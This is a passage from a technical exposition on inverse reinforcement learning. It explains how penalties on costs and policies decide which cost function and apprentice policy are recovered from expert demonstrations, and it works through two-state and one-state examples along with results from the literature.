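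At y = ½ the apprentice moves in both states and does ¼ worse than the expert under the true cost, which charges 1 per step in state 1 and lies outside this class. Ho and Ermon explain such failures in the same way: unless the class contains the expert's true cost, a policy can do as well as the expert on every cost in the class without behaving like the expert.

### Convex combinations of known costs

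The class of weighted averages excludes the zero cost when all the listed costs are nonnegative and none is zero everywhere. An analyst who does not know whether a feature is good or bad cannot rely on this condition. Syed and colleagues suggest adding the negative of each feature to the list in that case, but this puts the zero cost back in the class, because half of a feature plus half of its negative is zero. Syed and Schapire add an explicit zero feature as well, and note that the value of the game is then always zero, so their algorithm imitates the expert and no longer improves on a bad one. The value is zero because the cost player can guarantee a payoff of zero by choosing the zero cost.

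Excluding the zero cost still leaves many solutions. In the two-state example, suppose the list contains a cost of 1 per step in state 1 and a cost of 1 per step in state 2, with weights w and 1−w. The payoff is then (w − ½)(x + y). The apprentice policy is unique and equals the expert's, but every w from ½ to 1 is a solution. These solutions include the true cost, at w = 1, and a constant cost under which all policies tie, at w = ½.

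A suboptimal expert can leave a single cost as the solution, but for reasons that have little to do with the true cost. Suppose the expert stays in both states. Let cost A be 1 per step in state 1, and let cost B be k each time the agent stays in state 1. The expert's gap is ¼ under A and k/2 under B, and a mixture's gap is the corresponding weighted average. The solution is A if k is above ½, B if k is below ½, and every mixture if k is exactly ½, so it depends on the unit the analyst chose for B.

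Long lists are also impractical. Junca and Leiva point out that a list needs 2^(|S||A|) entries for its averages to cover every cost between −1 and 1. With 16 states and four actions, that is about 18 quintillion entries.

### Norm balls

The other common restriction limits the size of the weights but not their signs. The choice of norm determines the measure of distance between two policies. With weight vectors of length at most one, the cost player's best payoff is the Euclidean distance between the policies' expected feature totals. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022) prove in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* that this payoff is the sum of the absolute differences when each weight is between −1 and 1. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022) list further cases in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*. For example, costs that range freely between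 −1 and 1 give the total variation between occupancy measures, and costs that cannot change too fast from one state-action pair to another give the Wasserstein distance.

The choice of distance affects which policy counts as closest to the expert, but it does not determine the cost. The zero cost is at the centre of the ball, so it is always a solution. Viano and colleagues show that the true weights also solve the dual for the unit ball. The solutions form a convex set, so every scaled-down copy of the true cost is a solution too. If the expert is not optimal under any nonzero cost in the ball, zero is the only solution. Requiring the weights to have length exactly one would exclude zero, but the sphere is not convex, so the usual guarantee that a saddle point exists no longer applies.

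When the policy differs from the expert's, the cost player's best reply in a Euclidean ball is unique. It points in the direction of the difference, so it penalizes whatever the policy does more often than the expert. If all four costs in the two-state example can vary within a ball of radius one, the best reply depends on the learner's remaining error, even when that error is tiny.

| Remaining error | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
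| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays in 1 slightly too often | 0.82 | −0.41 | −0.41 | 0 |
| Moves from 2 slightly too often | 0 | 0.27 | −0.80 | 0.53 |

The expert is optimal under both costs. Once the policy matches the expert's exactly, the payoff is the same for both costs and for the zero cost.

### What decides the returned cost

Junca and Leiva describe the standard formulation as finding an arbitrary element of the inverse-feasible set. In practice, the choice depends on the algorithm and its starting point. With the list of two state costs, every w from ½ to 1 is a solution. The simplex method for linear programmes stops at a corner, so it returns either the uninformative constant cost at ½ or the true cost at 1. An interior-point method, which approaches the solution set through the inside of the feasible region, converges to about 0.85. A gradient method that starts at the expert's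 policy with w = 0.6 stays there, because neither player can gain by moving. From other starting points, simple gradient methods may circle the solutions without converging.

Junca and Leiva start each run of their algorithm from a random cost, value function and policy, and report the average over many runs, from 20 in a gridworld to 1,000 in an inventory problem. Averaging makes the result more repeatable. When there is no penalty and the expert is optimal, the solution set is convex, so the average of several exact solutions is also a solution. But the distribution of starting points can affect which solution the average gives.

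Junca and Leiva also compared two cost classes on the inventory problem without any penalty. The true cost in that problem combines three known features, which are ordering, holding and sales. Restricting the cost to weighted averages of these features reduced the unknowns from one per state-action pair to three, and the cost settled in fewer iterations. But with more inventory levels, the class of all costs between −1 and 1 produced policies with lower true cost. They suggest that the smaller class may be too rigid to adapt to the algorithm's random errors. Neither comparison tests whether the recovered cost is correct, since an algorithm can settle quickly on an arbitrary solution and a good policy is compatible with many costs.

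The choice of cost matters once the environment changes. If the two actions in state 1 swap their effects, as in the earlier rewiring, the first cost in the table above predicts that the agent will stay in state 1, and the second predicts that it will go to state 2. Two runs on the same demonstrations could therefore give opposite predictions, even though both apprentices behave almost exactly like the expert in the original environment.

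## How a strongly convex penalty on the cost makes the solution unique

Two runs can disagree because the unpenalised problem has no criterion for choosing between inverse-feasible costs. Junca and Leiva add one by favouring costs close to a prior cost ĉ, a guess at the true cost made without looking at the expert's behaviour.

### From a projection to a penalty

When the expert is optimal under some cost in the allowed class C, Junca and Leiva look for the inverse-feasible cost nearest to ĉ by minimising ‖c − ĉ‖², the sum of the squared differences over all state-action pairs. If C is closed and convex, so is the inverse-feasible set. A nonempty closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given point, so this projection alone gives a unique cost.

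The method works poorly when the expert makes mistakes. The problem is infeasible for a suboptimal expert only if C excludes degenerate costs, a condition missing from Junca and Leiva's description. Their class C contains every cost with entries between −1 and 1, so it includes the zero cost, which is inverse-feasible for any expert. If the expert takes every action in every state with positive probability, the only inverse-feasible costs are the shaping terms, and the one nearest to ĉ makes all policies equally good.

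Their remedy is to stop requiring exact optimality and to charge for the expert's suboptimality instead:

minimise α‖c − ĉ‖² + G(c) over all c in C.

The penalty weight α is positive, and G(c) is the expert's suboptimality gap, as before. Chan and colleagues discuss this gap for optimisation problems in general and call it the absolute suboptimality loss. They note that minimising it is often tractable, especially when the agent's problem is linear, but has no statistical guarantees.

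The smallest example has one state and two actions, so the occupancy measure is the pair of action probabilities. The expert always takes the first action, so μ_E = (1, 0). Here α = 1, and the prior cost is ĉ = (0.5, −0.1), which wrongly gives the second action the lower cost. The expert is optimal when the first action's cost is no higher than the second's. Otherwise, the gap is the first cost minus the second.

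| Cost c | Penalty | Gap G(c) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, −0.1), the prior | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.25, 0.15) | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

Moving from the prior towards (0.2, 0.2) reduces the gap faster than it increases the penalty. Past that point the gap stays at zero while the penalty keeps growing, so the minimiser is c* = (0.2, 0.2).

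### The saddle-point form

By linear programming duality, G(c) is the smallest value of ⟨μ_E, c − Bv⟩ over all functions v of the state with Bv ≤ c. The problem is therefore to choose c and v together, subject to that inequality. Attaching a multiplier μ(s,a) ≥ 0 to the inequality at each state-action pair gives the saddle form:

min over (c,v), max over μ ≥ 0, of α‖c − ĉ‖² + ⟨μ_E − μ, c − Bv⟩.

As in the saddle form of the planning problem, optimizing over v forces the multipliers μ to satisfy the flow constraint. At a saddle point, μ is therefore an occupancy measure, and the corresponding policy is the apprentice policy.

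Once μ satisfies the flow constraint, v drops out and α‖c − ĉ‖² − ⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩ remains. This is the earlier game with the sign reversed and a penalty added to the cost player's choice. In the earlier notation, the policy player minimises and the cost player maximises

⟨μ − μ_E, c⟩ − α‖c − ĉ‖².

Setting α = 0 recovers the unpenalised game and its many solutions.

### Why there is only one minimiser

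The lowest achievable expected cost under a cost function c is ℓ(c) = min_μ ⟨μ,c⟩, where μ ranges over all occupancy measures. For any fixed policy, expected cost is linear in c, so ℓ is a minimum of linear functions.

A minimum of linear functions is concave. Take two costs c₁ and c₂, and let μ be optimal under their average. Its expected cost under the average is ½⟨μ,c₁⟩ + ½⟨μ,c₂⟩, which is at least ½ℓ(c₁) + ½ℓ(c₂) because ℓ(c) is the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve under c. The same argument works for any other weighting. An agent can choose a different policy for each cost when it faces c₁ and c₂ separately, but has to use one policy for both when it faces their average.

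The gap G(c) = ⟨μ_E,c⟩ − ℓ(c) is convex because it is a linear function minus a concave one. It is also piecewise linear, with one piece for each deterministic policy that can be optimal, so it cannot determine a unique cost by itself.

The penalty supplies the missing curvature. For any two vectors a and b,

‖(a+b)/2‖² = ½‖a‖² + ½‖b‖² − ¼‖a−b‖².

Let F(c) = α‖c − ĉ‖² + G(c) be the whole objective. Applying the identity to the penalty and convexity to the gap gives

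F((c₁+c₂)/2) ≤ ½F(c₁) + ½F(c₂) − (α/4)‖c₁ − c₂‖².

This is strong convexity with constant 2α.

F therefore has exactly one minimiser in C. If there were two, c₁ and c₂, their midpoint would also lie in C because C is convex, and F would be lower there by at least (α/4)‖c₁ − c₂‖².

The same curvature limits how far an approximate solution can be from the exact one. For every c in C,

F(c) ≥ F(c*) + α‖c − c*‖².

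A cost whose objective value is within ε of the minimum is therefore within √(ε/α) of c*. For example, if α = 1, a cost whose objective value is within 0.01 of the minimum is within 0.1 of c*.

The proof holds even if the expert is not optimal and the true cost is outside C. But C must be convex, or the solution may not be unique. Suppose an analyst excludes the zero cost by requiring c to have length exactly one, and sets ĉ = 0. Every allowed cost then has the same penalty, α, so in the one-state example, all the costs on the half-circle where the first action costs no more than the second remain tied.

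Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, prove a similar result for linear-quadratic control, where the state evolves linearly and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the action. They give uniqueness as a reason for adding a strongly convex penalty, and also derive its curvature from the concavity of the lowest achievable cost. Their game isn't convex in the policy, but each cost in their setting has only one optimal policy, so two saddle points with the same cost also have the same policy. In a finite MDP, a cost can have many optimal policies, so the uniqueness of the apprentice needs a separate argument.

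### When the value function is unique

The saddle form also contains v, which the penalty doesn't act on. With c* fixed, v solves the dual of the planning problem for c*, so it cannot exceed the optimal value function V*. If every state has a positive starting probability, as Junca and Leiva assume, any v below V* in some state gives a lower dual objective, so v = V* is the only solution.

Without that assumption, v can be ambiguous even though the cost is unique. In the two-state example, if the prior is the true cost and the process always starts in state 2, the expert is optimal under the prior, so c* = ĉ. State 2 has value 0 and the optimal policy never leaves it. The inequality Bv ≤ c* then allows v(1) to be anything from 0 to 1, although the true value of state 1 is 1. An analyst who wants values for unvisited states should compute them from c* by ordinary planning instead of using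 the solver's v.

### The stationarity condition

At a saddle point, c* minimises the objective with μ and v held fixed. If c* is inside C, so that it can move a little in any direction, the derivative with respect to every entry of c must be zero:

2α(c* − ĉ) = μ − μ_E.

The selected cost is higher than the prior where the apprentice spends more time than the expert, and lower where it spends less. Each adjustment is the difference in time divided by 2α.

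Rearranged, the condition is μ = μ_E + 2α(c* − ĉ). Every quantity on the right is fixed, because c* is unique, so the apprentice's occupancy measure is unique too. If every state has a positive starting probability, the apprentice visits every state, so its policy is unique as well. In the one-state example,

μ = (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.3, 0.3) = (0.4, 0.6).

The apprentice takes the second action 60% of the time, although the expert never takes it. More generally, the condition gives μ = μ_E only if c* = ĉ, which requires the expert to be optimal under the prior. Cai and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the policy at any saddle point in their setting is the expert's. With a penalty, the corresponding condition allows this only when the selected cost minimises the penalty alone, or when the limits of the cost class account for the difference.

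The condition also provides information that optimality under c* does not. Under (0.2, 0.2) both actions cost the same, so every policy is optimal and a planner could return any of them. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example, in which an occupancy of (¼, ¾) is the unique optimum only because a constraint limits the second action.

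Junca and Leiva characterise their solution as a cost c, its optimal value function and an apprentice policy that is optimal under that cost. These properties are necessary, but any cost satisfies them when paired with its optimal value function and an optimal policy. The stationarity condition in c singles out one cost and one apprentice, and it appears in their paper as the gradient their algorithm follows.

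The condition changes if c* is on the boundary of C. Suppose the analyst caps both costs at 0.1 in the one-state example, so that the unique minimiser is (0.1, 0.1). If the apprentice takes the second action with probability q, the cost player's best reply without the cap would be 0.5 − q/2 and −0.1 + q/2. Both are at or above the cap for every q from 0.4 to 0.8, so the best reply with the cap is (0.1, 0.1) throughout that range, and the apprentice's policy is not unique even though the cost is.

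A simple check can rule this out. Each entry of μ − μ_E is between −1 and 1, so without bounds each entry of c* would be within 1/(2α) of the prior ĉ. If every entry of ĉ is further than that from the bounds, the bounds have no effect. With α = 1 and costs between −1 and 1, this holds when every entry of ĉ is strictly between −½ and ½. With α = 0.1, the value in Junca and Leiva's first inventory experiment, entries could move by up to 5, so the check can't rule out an effect, although the actual movement may be much smaller.

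### Eliminating the cost

Since the cost player's best reply has a formula, the cost can be removed from the game altogether. For any μ, the best reply is

c = ĉ + (μ − μ_E)/(2α),

again assuming that the bounds on C have no effect. Substituting it into the payoff gives

⟨μ − μ_E, ĉ⟩ + ‖μ − μ_E‖²/(2α) − ‖μ − μ_E‖²/(4α).

The last two terms combine, and ⟨μ_E,ĉ⟩ is a constant, so the policy player's problem is to

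minimise ⟨μ,ĉ⟩ + ‖μ − μ_E‖²/(4α) over all occupancy measures μ.

This is ordinary planning under the prior cost, with an added term that penalizes departures from the expert. Solving it gives the apprentice, and the best-reply formula then gives c*. In the one-state example, with probability q on the second action, the objective is 0.5 − 0.6q + 0.5q², which is lowest at q = 0.6. The objective's curvature in μ gives a second proof that the apprentice is unique.

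Completing the square shows that, up to a constant, the objective is the squared distance from μ to the point μ_E − 2αĉ, divided by 4α. The apprentice is therefore the point nearest to μ_E − 2αĉ in the polytope of occupancy measures. Subtracting 2αĉ shifts the expert's occupancy measure μ_E in the direction that lowers cost under the prior. In the example, this shift takes (1, 0) to (0, 0.2), and the nearest pair of probabilities is (0.4, 0.6).

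When costs were confined to a ball, the selected cost depended on the learner's last error. The best-reply formula also shows why the penalty removes this dependence, since policies that are close together now produce replies that are close together.

### Other convex penalties

Ho and Ermon derived the general form of this elimination for any convex cost penalty ψ(c). Their formula includes an entropy term for the policy. Without that term, the apprentice's occupancy measure is a solution of

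minimise ψ\*(μ − μ_E), where ψ\*(x) = max over c of { ⟨x,c⟩ − ψ(c) }.

This convex conjugate measures how far the apprentice is from the expert, and the choice of penalty determines the measure.

| Cost penalty ψ(c) | What the policy player minimises |
| --- | --- |
| α‖c − ĉ‖² | ⟨μ − μ_E, ĉ⟩ + ‖μ − μ_E‖²/(4α) |
| Zero inside C, infinite outside | The largest excess over the expert's cost, across all costs in C |
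| Constant | A constant if μ = μ_E, infinity otherwise |

The second row is the unpenalised game on a class C, and the third requires an exact match with the expert. Both penalties are convex but not strongly convex, so neither makes the cost unique. Combining the first two rows, with a squared penalty and bounds on each cost, gives a measure that is quadratic for small differences and linear once a cost reaches its bound.

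If ψ is strongly convex, the maximisation over c has one solution for each μ, and the game has one cost. If ψ is also differentiable at that cost, its gradient there must equal μ − μ_E, so the apprentice is also unique. Caps on the cost create corners where ψ has no single gradient, which is why the apprentice in the capped example could vary.

Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, prove a version of the formula that gives later states more weight than ordinary discounting does. They describe the result as a Nash equilibrium between policies and costs. They assume only that ψ is convex, so the equilibrium cost need not be unique. *IQ-Learn* (2021) does prove that there is a unique saddle point in a game over policies and Q-functions, which assign a long-run value to each state-action pair. That game uses a concave function of the reward in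 place of the penalty.

### Errors in the expert's data

In practice the analyst estimates μ_E from a finite record. Suppose the estimate changes from μ_E to μ_E′, a distance δ, and the selected cost changes from c* to c′. The lowest achievable cost ℓ(c) doesn't depend on the expert, so the two objectives F and F′ differ only by the linear term ⟨μ_E′ − μ_E, c⟩. Strong convexity gives one inequality for each objective:

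F(c′) ≥ F(c\*) + α‖c′ − c\*‖² and F′(c\*) ≥ F′(c′) + α‖c′ − c\*‖².

Adding them and cancelling the common terms leaves

⟨μ_E′ − μ_E, c\* − c′⟩ ≥ 2α‖c′ − c\*‖².

The left side is at most δ‖c′ − c\*‖, so

‖c′ − c\*‖ ≤ δ/(2α).

The bound holds for any closed convex class, including one with active bounds. It also holds when the estimate violates the flow constraint, as estimates from finite samples usually do, provided the gap still compares the estimated expert cost with the true ℓ(c). In the saddle form, this means replacing ⟨μ_E,Bv⟩ with (1−γ) Σ ν₀(s)v(s).

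If the analyst can draw independent state-action pairs from the expert's occupancy measure, as Junca and Leiva assume, the root-mean-square error in the estimate of μ_E after n draws is at most 1/√n. The root-mean-square error in c\* is then at most 1/(2α√n), which is 0.05 for α = 0.1 and 10,000 draws. This bound limits the distance from the cost that perfect data would select, which may itself be far from the true cost.

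The projection that Junca and Leiva started from also gives a unique cost, but that cost can change abruptly when the data change slightly. If the expert in the one-state problem always takes the first action, the prior ĉ = (0, 1) already fits, so the projection returns it. If the expert instead takes the second action 1% of the time, exact optimality requires the two actions to have equal cost, and the projection jumps to (0.5, 0.5). With α = 1, the solution of the penalised problem moves only to (0.005, 0.995), which is exactly the distance δ/2 that the bound allows.

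*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound in a study of language models trained on demonstrations. The reward at the saddle point differs from the best reply to another policy by at most that policy's distance from the expert, divided by the strong-convexity constant. The proof assumes that the policy at the saddle point matches the expert exactly. When the prior conflicts with the expert's behaviour, the relevant distance is from the apprentice instead. In the first one-state example, a learner that copies the expert has distance zero from it, but the best reply to that learner is the prior (0.5, −0.1), which is 0.42 away from c\*.

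### Penalising feature weights

If the cost is a weighted sum of features, c_w = Σ wⱼφⱼ, the analyst can penalise the weights:

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + G(c_w), with λ > 0.

The cost is linear in w, so the gap is convex in w, and the sum of the gap and the penalty is strongly convex with constant λ. By the same proof as before, exactly one weight vector in any closed convex class solves the problem.

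This holds even if the list contains the same feature twice. The cost and the gap then depend only on the sum of the two weights, but for a given sum the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal. A penalty on the cost itself, α‖c_w − ĉ‖², would determine the sum but not the individual weights.

If the penalty is centred at zero and w = 0 is allowed, the unique solution is the zero cost, whatever the expert does, because both the penalty and the gap are zero there. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) excludes zero weights as trivial. To avoid the zero solution, the analyst can restrict the weights, for example to nonnegative values that sum to one, or centre the penalty at nonzero prior weights ŵ.

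Another option is to require a margin between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) formulates inverse reinforcement learning as a quadratic programme with a soft margin, which allows shortfalls but penalises them. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose an augmented loss for inconsistent data. In special cases, it is equivalent to a structured support vector machine, a standard margin-based method for predicting complex outputs.

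Restricting the class makes the solution nonzero but not necessarily informative. In the two-state example, suppose one feature assigns a cost of 1 per step in state 1 and the other does the same in state 2, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The penalised solution is (½, ½), which gives a constant cost of ½. If the analyst lists the first feature twice, each of the three weights becomes ⅓, so the cost is ⅔ in state 1 and ⅓ in state 2. Both solutions are unique, but the redundant feature changed the cost.

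The apprentice policy is less tightly determined than before. Write fⱼ(μ) = ⟨μ,φⱼ⟩ for the policy's average of feature j. With a penalty centred at ŵ and a solution inside the class, the stationarity condition is

λ(w\* − ŵ) = f(μ) − f(μ_E).

This fixes the apprentice's feature averages, but different policies can have the same averages. Suppose again that the only feature in the two-state example is staying in state 1, and let the prior weight be 1. The expert is optimal under that weight, so w\* = 1, but the apprentice's behaviour in state 2 is still as free as in the unpenalised game.

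*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) considers agents whose policies are softened by an entropy term, with no penalty on the weights. The curvature of the entropy term makes the fitted policy unique, but more than one set of weights can produce that policy.

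## Entropy and other penalties on the policy

An entropy term acts on the policy, whereas the terms α‖c − ĉ‖² and (λ/2)‖w‖² act on the cost. Researchers call both kinds of term regularisation, but a policy penalty makes the best policy for each cost unique, and many costs may still share that policy. A cost penalty selects exactly one cost for each expert, though many policies may be optimal under it.

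The usual policy penalty is negative entropy with weight τ. In each state s the agent pays the expected cost of its action plus

τ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

where the logarithm is natural. This term is zero for a deterministic choice and −τ log|A| for a uniform one, so randomness lowers the total. A larger τ makes the agent accept more cost in exchange for randomness.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived this penalty from feature matching. They call feature matching ill-posed because usually no optimal policy has the expert's feature totals, while many random policies do. They choose the matching policy with the highest causal entropy, which is the sum over time of the uncertainty in each action given the states and actions up to that point. "Causal" means that an action's probability may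 not depend on future states. A maximum entropy method from 2008 lacked this restriction, which matters when transitions are random.

As in occupancy matching, the multipliers on the constraints define a cost, here through its feature weights. The solution is a softened version of the Bellman equation. With discounting and a general τ, it reads

- Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]
- V(s) = −τ log Σₐ exp(−Q(s,a)/τ)
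- π(a|s) = exp((V(s) − Q(s,a))/τ).

The second line replaces the minimum over actions with a smooth approximation. In the third line, an action whose long-run cost is τ higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times less likely to be chosen. As τ goes to zero, the recursion becomes the ordinary Bellman equation. Ziebart and colleagues used a fixed number of periods and τ = 1.

To fit the weights, the analyst compares the expert's feature totals with the model's. If the expert accumulates more of a feature, the analyst lowers that feature's cost. At the solution, the totals agree. The resulting policy also has the lowest worst-case log-loss for predicting actions among all predictors based only on the feature totals and the transitions.

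Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy on a simulated helicopter. They generated five demonstration flights of 100 steps each by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering. Maximum margin planning, a rival method, learned a cost whose optimal controller performed poorly, because no cost made behaviour like the demonstrations optimal. The optimal controller for the cost learned with maximum causal entropy did better than the demonstrations under the true cost. This comparison measured performance, and many different costs could have led to the same result.

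The proof of the softened equations assumes that every action has positive probability, which fails if the expert never takes some action. Ziebart and colleagues suggest requiring the feature totals to match only within a small margin. They also note that uncertainty about the expert's totals leads to a penalty on the weights, so a cost penalty appears even in this entropy-based method.

### Any strongly convex policy penalty

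Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replaced negative entropy with any strongly convex function Ω of the action probabilities. In each state the agent chooses probabilities p to minimise

Σₐ p(a)Q(s,a) + τΩ(p).

The first term is linear in p and the second is strongly convex, so exactly one p is best for each Q. Q is also unique. Updating any two value functions with the penalised Bellman equation shrinks the distance between them by at least the factor γ, so only one function solves the equation. That function determines Q, and Q determines the policy. Without the penalty, the optimal value function is still unique, but several actions can tie for best.

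With an entropy penalty on the policy, a constant cost fits only a uniform expert. It adds the same total to every policy, so only the penalty affects the choice, and the best policy is uniform. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the main reason for penalising the policy. The same argument applies to the zero cost and to every pure shaping term. Jeon and colleagues state the result for any convex penalty, but it depends on the penalty's curvature. Ω = 0 is convex, yet it makes every policy optimal again under a constant cost.

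Adding a constant to an informative cost is another matter. It still changes no choice, so the level of the cost remains free.

The penalised policy usually does worse than the optimal policy when both are judged by the cost alone. Geist and colleagues bound this loss, in any state, by the range of the penalty divided by 1−γ. For entropy the bound is τ log|A|/(1−γ). In the two-state example, with the true cost and τ = 1, the bound is 1.39 and the actual loss is 0.38 from either state.

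*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the entropy-penalised problem is the linear programme over occupancy measures with a conditional entropy term added to the objective. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that every policy penalty is a special case of a penalty on the occupancy measure μ. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a penalty that is strongly convex in the policy is also strongly convex in μ, provided that every policy spends at least some minimum share of time in every state. The strong convexity constant is proportional to that minimum and to the inverse square of the effective horizon, so the penalty is only weakly curved in μ when some state is rarely visited.

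### The costs that fit a given policy

Suppose the expert minimises cost plus the entropy penalty, and the analyst knows τ and the expert's policy π_E. Taking logarithms in the formula for the policy gives τ log π_E(a|s) = V(s) − c(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Hence

c(s,a) = −τ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

with v = V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that v can be any function of the state, and that no other costs fit.

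To see why v is arbitrary, pick any v and define c by the formula. Then Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] equals v(s) − τ log π_E(a|s). Putting this into the softened minimum gives

−τ log Σₐ exp(−v(s)/τ) π_E(a|s) = v(s),

because the expert's probabilities sum to one. So v solves the penalised Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function for c, and the corresponding policy is π_E.

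The formula is again c = Bv + slack, but the slack is now −τ log π_E(a|s), which the behaviour determines completely. The slack is larger for actions that are taken less often.

In the two-state example with τ = 1, an expert with the true cost has about a 62% chance of moving when in state 1 and of staying when in state 2. The value function is v = (0.05, −0.95).

| | Stay in 1 | Move from 1 | Stay in 2 | Move from 2 |
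| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's probability | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| −log π_E | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Shaping term Bv | 0.03 | 0.53 | −0.47 | −0.97 |
| Cost c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The analyst knows the second row but not the third. The two inequalities that described the feasible costs of the deterministic expert become two equations:

2c(1,stay) − c(1,move) − c(2,stay) = 1 and 2c(2,move) + c(1,move) − 3c(2,stay) = 1.

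Four unknown costs and two equations leave two free dimensions, whereas the deterministic expert left four. In general, Cao and colleagues count |S||A| entries in a cost and |S|(|A|−1) independent numbers in a policy, which leaves |S| free dimensions, one for each entry of v.

Without a policy penalty, this expert's behavior would also leave two dimensions of ambiguity, but they would contain only pure shaping terms. Under the entropy model, the 62–38 split implies a long-run difference of ½ between the actions. The extra information comes from the assumption about how the expert makes mistakes. If an expert erred 20% of the time regardless of the stakes, the analyst would infer the same difference in every two-action state, whatever the true costs.

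The assumption also fixes the scale of the cost, but only if the analyst knows τ. A policy depends only on the ratio of cost to τ, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Setting v = 0 gives the simplest cost that fits, −τ log π_E(a|s). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls the corresponding reward myopic because an agent can act optimally under it without looking ahead. In the example, this cost is 0.97 for staying in state 1 and 0.47 for moving. If the two actions in state 1 swap effects, an agent with this cost keeps the same action probabilities and so stays in state 1 with probability 0.62, whereas under the true cost it would move to state 2 with that probability. The choice of v therefore matters, and data from a single environment cannot guide it, although Cao and colleagues also show that adding suitable data from a second environment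 can determine the cost up to a constant.

### Other penalties and actions never taken

Jeon and colleagues found a cost that fits the expert for a general differentiable Ω. With p = π_E(·|s) and Ω′ₐ for the derivative of Ω with respect to p(a), it is

c(s,a) = τ[ −Ω′ₐ(p) + Σ p(a′)Ω′ₐ′(p) − Ω(p) ], where the sum runs over all actions a′.

For negative entropy this reduces to −τ log π_E(a|s). Under this cost, the agent's penalised total measures how far its policy departs from the expert's at each step, so copying the expert is the only optimal choice. The departure is measured by the Bregman divergence of Ω, which is the amount by which Ω exceeds its tangent at the expert's probabilities. Jeon and colleagues also show that adding a shaping term gives further solutions, but do not prove that no others exist.

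The recovered cost depends on the choice of Ω. With one state, two actions, τ = 1 and an expert who chooses the first action 80% of the time, the entropy penalty implies that the second action's cost is ln 4 ≈ 1.386 higher than the first's. Under the negative Tsallis entropy Ω(p) = ½(Σ p(a)² − 1), which Geist and colleagues also discuss, the difference is 0.6, the gap between the two probabilities. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either penalty.

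The two penalties differ more sharply when the expert never takes the second action. The slope of p log p is infinitely steep at p = 0, so an entropy-penalised agent gives every action some probability, however large its finite cost. The Tsallis penalty has a finite slope there, and the agent stops taking the second action once it costs at least 1 more than the first. Every difference of 1 or more then explains the expert's behaviour equally well, so the ambiguity about untaken actions returns even though Ω is strongly convex.

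*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the closed form to any strongly convex differentiable penalty by inverting the map from Q to the policy. But the inversion works, up to a constant in each state, only if every action has positive probability. The paper does exclude deterministic experts, since their behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much.

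Jeon and colleagues encountered the problem of untaken actions in an experiment with one state and four actions. When the expert took all four, with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.4, their algorithm recovered the rewards in the formula. When the expert took only two, an unrestricted neural network got the rewards of the other two wrong because it lacked samples of them. A network that represented the reward through a probability distribution recovered them, because its probabilities had to sum to one and so the data on the two observed actions also constrained the unobserved ones.

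Jeon and colleagues tested imitation and reward recovery separately on simulated robots. The learned policies matched the expert's score on three of four walking and running tasks. But new agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards did not closely match the expert's behaviour. The researchers suspect that probability densities over continuous actions made training too noisy.

### Which directions the data fix

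When the cost is a weighted sum of features, we can use the curvature of the loss to find which combinations of weights the behaviour determines. The loss is again the suboptimality gap, now with the policy penalty included: the expert's penalised cost minus the lowest achievable penalised cost. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this gap equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions of the expert and the best policy for the candidate cost. This divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two distributions give a trajectory, and is zero only when the distributions agree.

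Minimising the gap is therefore closely related to maximum likelihood. For linear rewards, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the gradient of the log-likelihood is the difference in feature totals. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the two problems agree given unlimited data, and on finite data if the transitions are deterministic. If the transitions are random, chance also affects which states the expert reaches in a finite record, and this affects the two objectives differently. The gap is still convex in the weights, but the likelihood problem may not be.

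The Hessian of the gap, its matrix of second derivatives, is E[ZZᵀ]/τ, where Z is a vector with one entry per feature. Each entry sums, along a trajectory, the differences between the feature's expected future total after the action taken and the average of that total over the policy's actions in the same state. The Hessian also equals τ times the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities of trajectories respond to the weights. The gap has zero curvature in a direction exactly when moving the weights along it leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these flat directions are the same at every weight vector, so they can be found from the Hessian at any one point.

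The two-state example shows the pattern. Let the cost be w₁ per step in state 1 and w₂ per step in state 2, with τ = 1 and equal starting probabilities. At the true weights (1, 0) the Hessian of the normalised gap is

0.059 × [ 1, −1 ; −1, 1 ].

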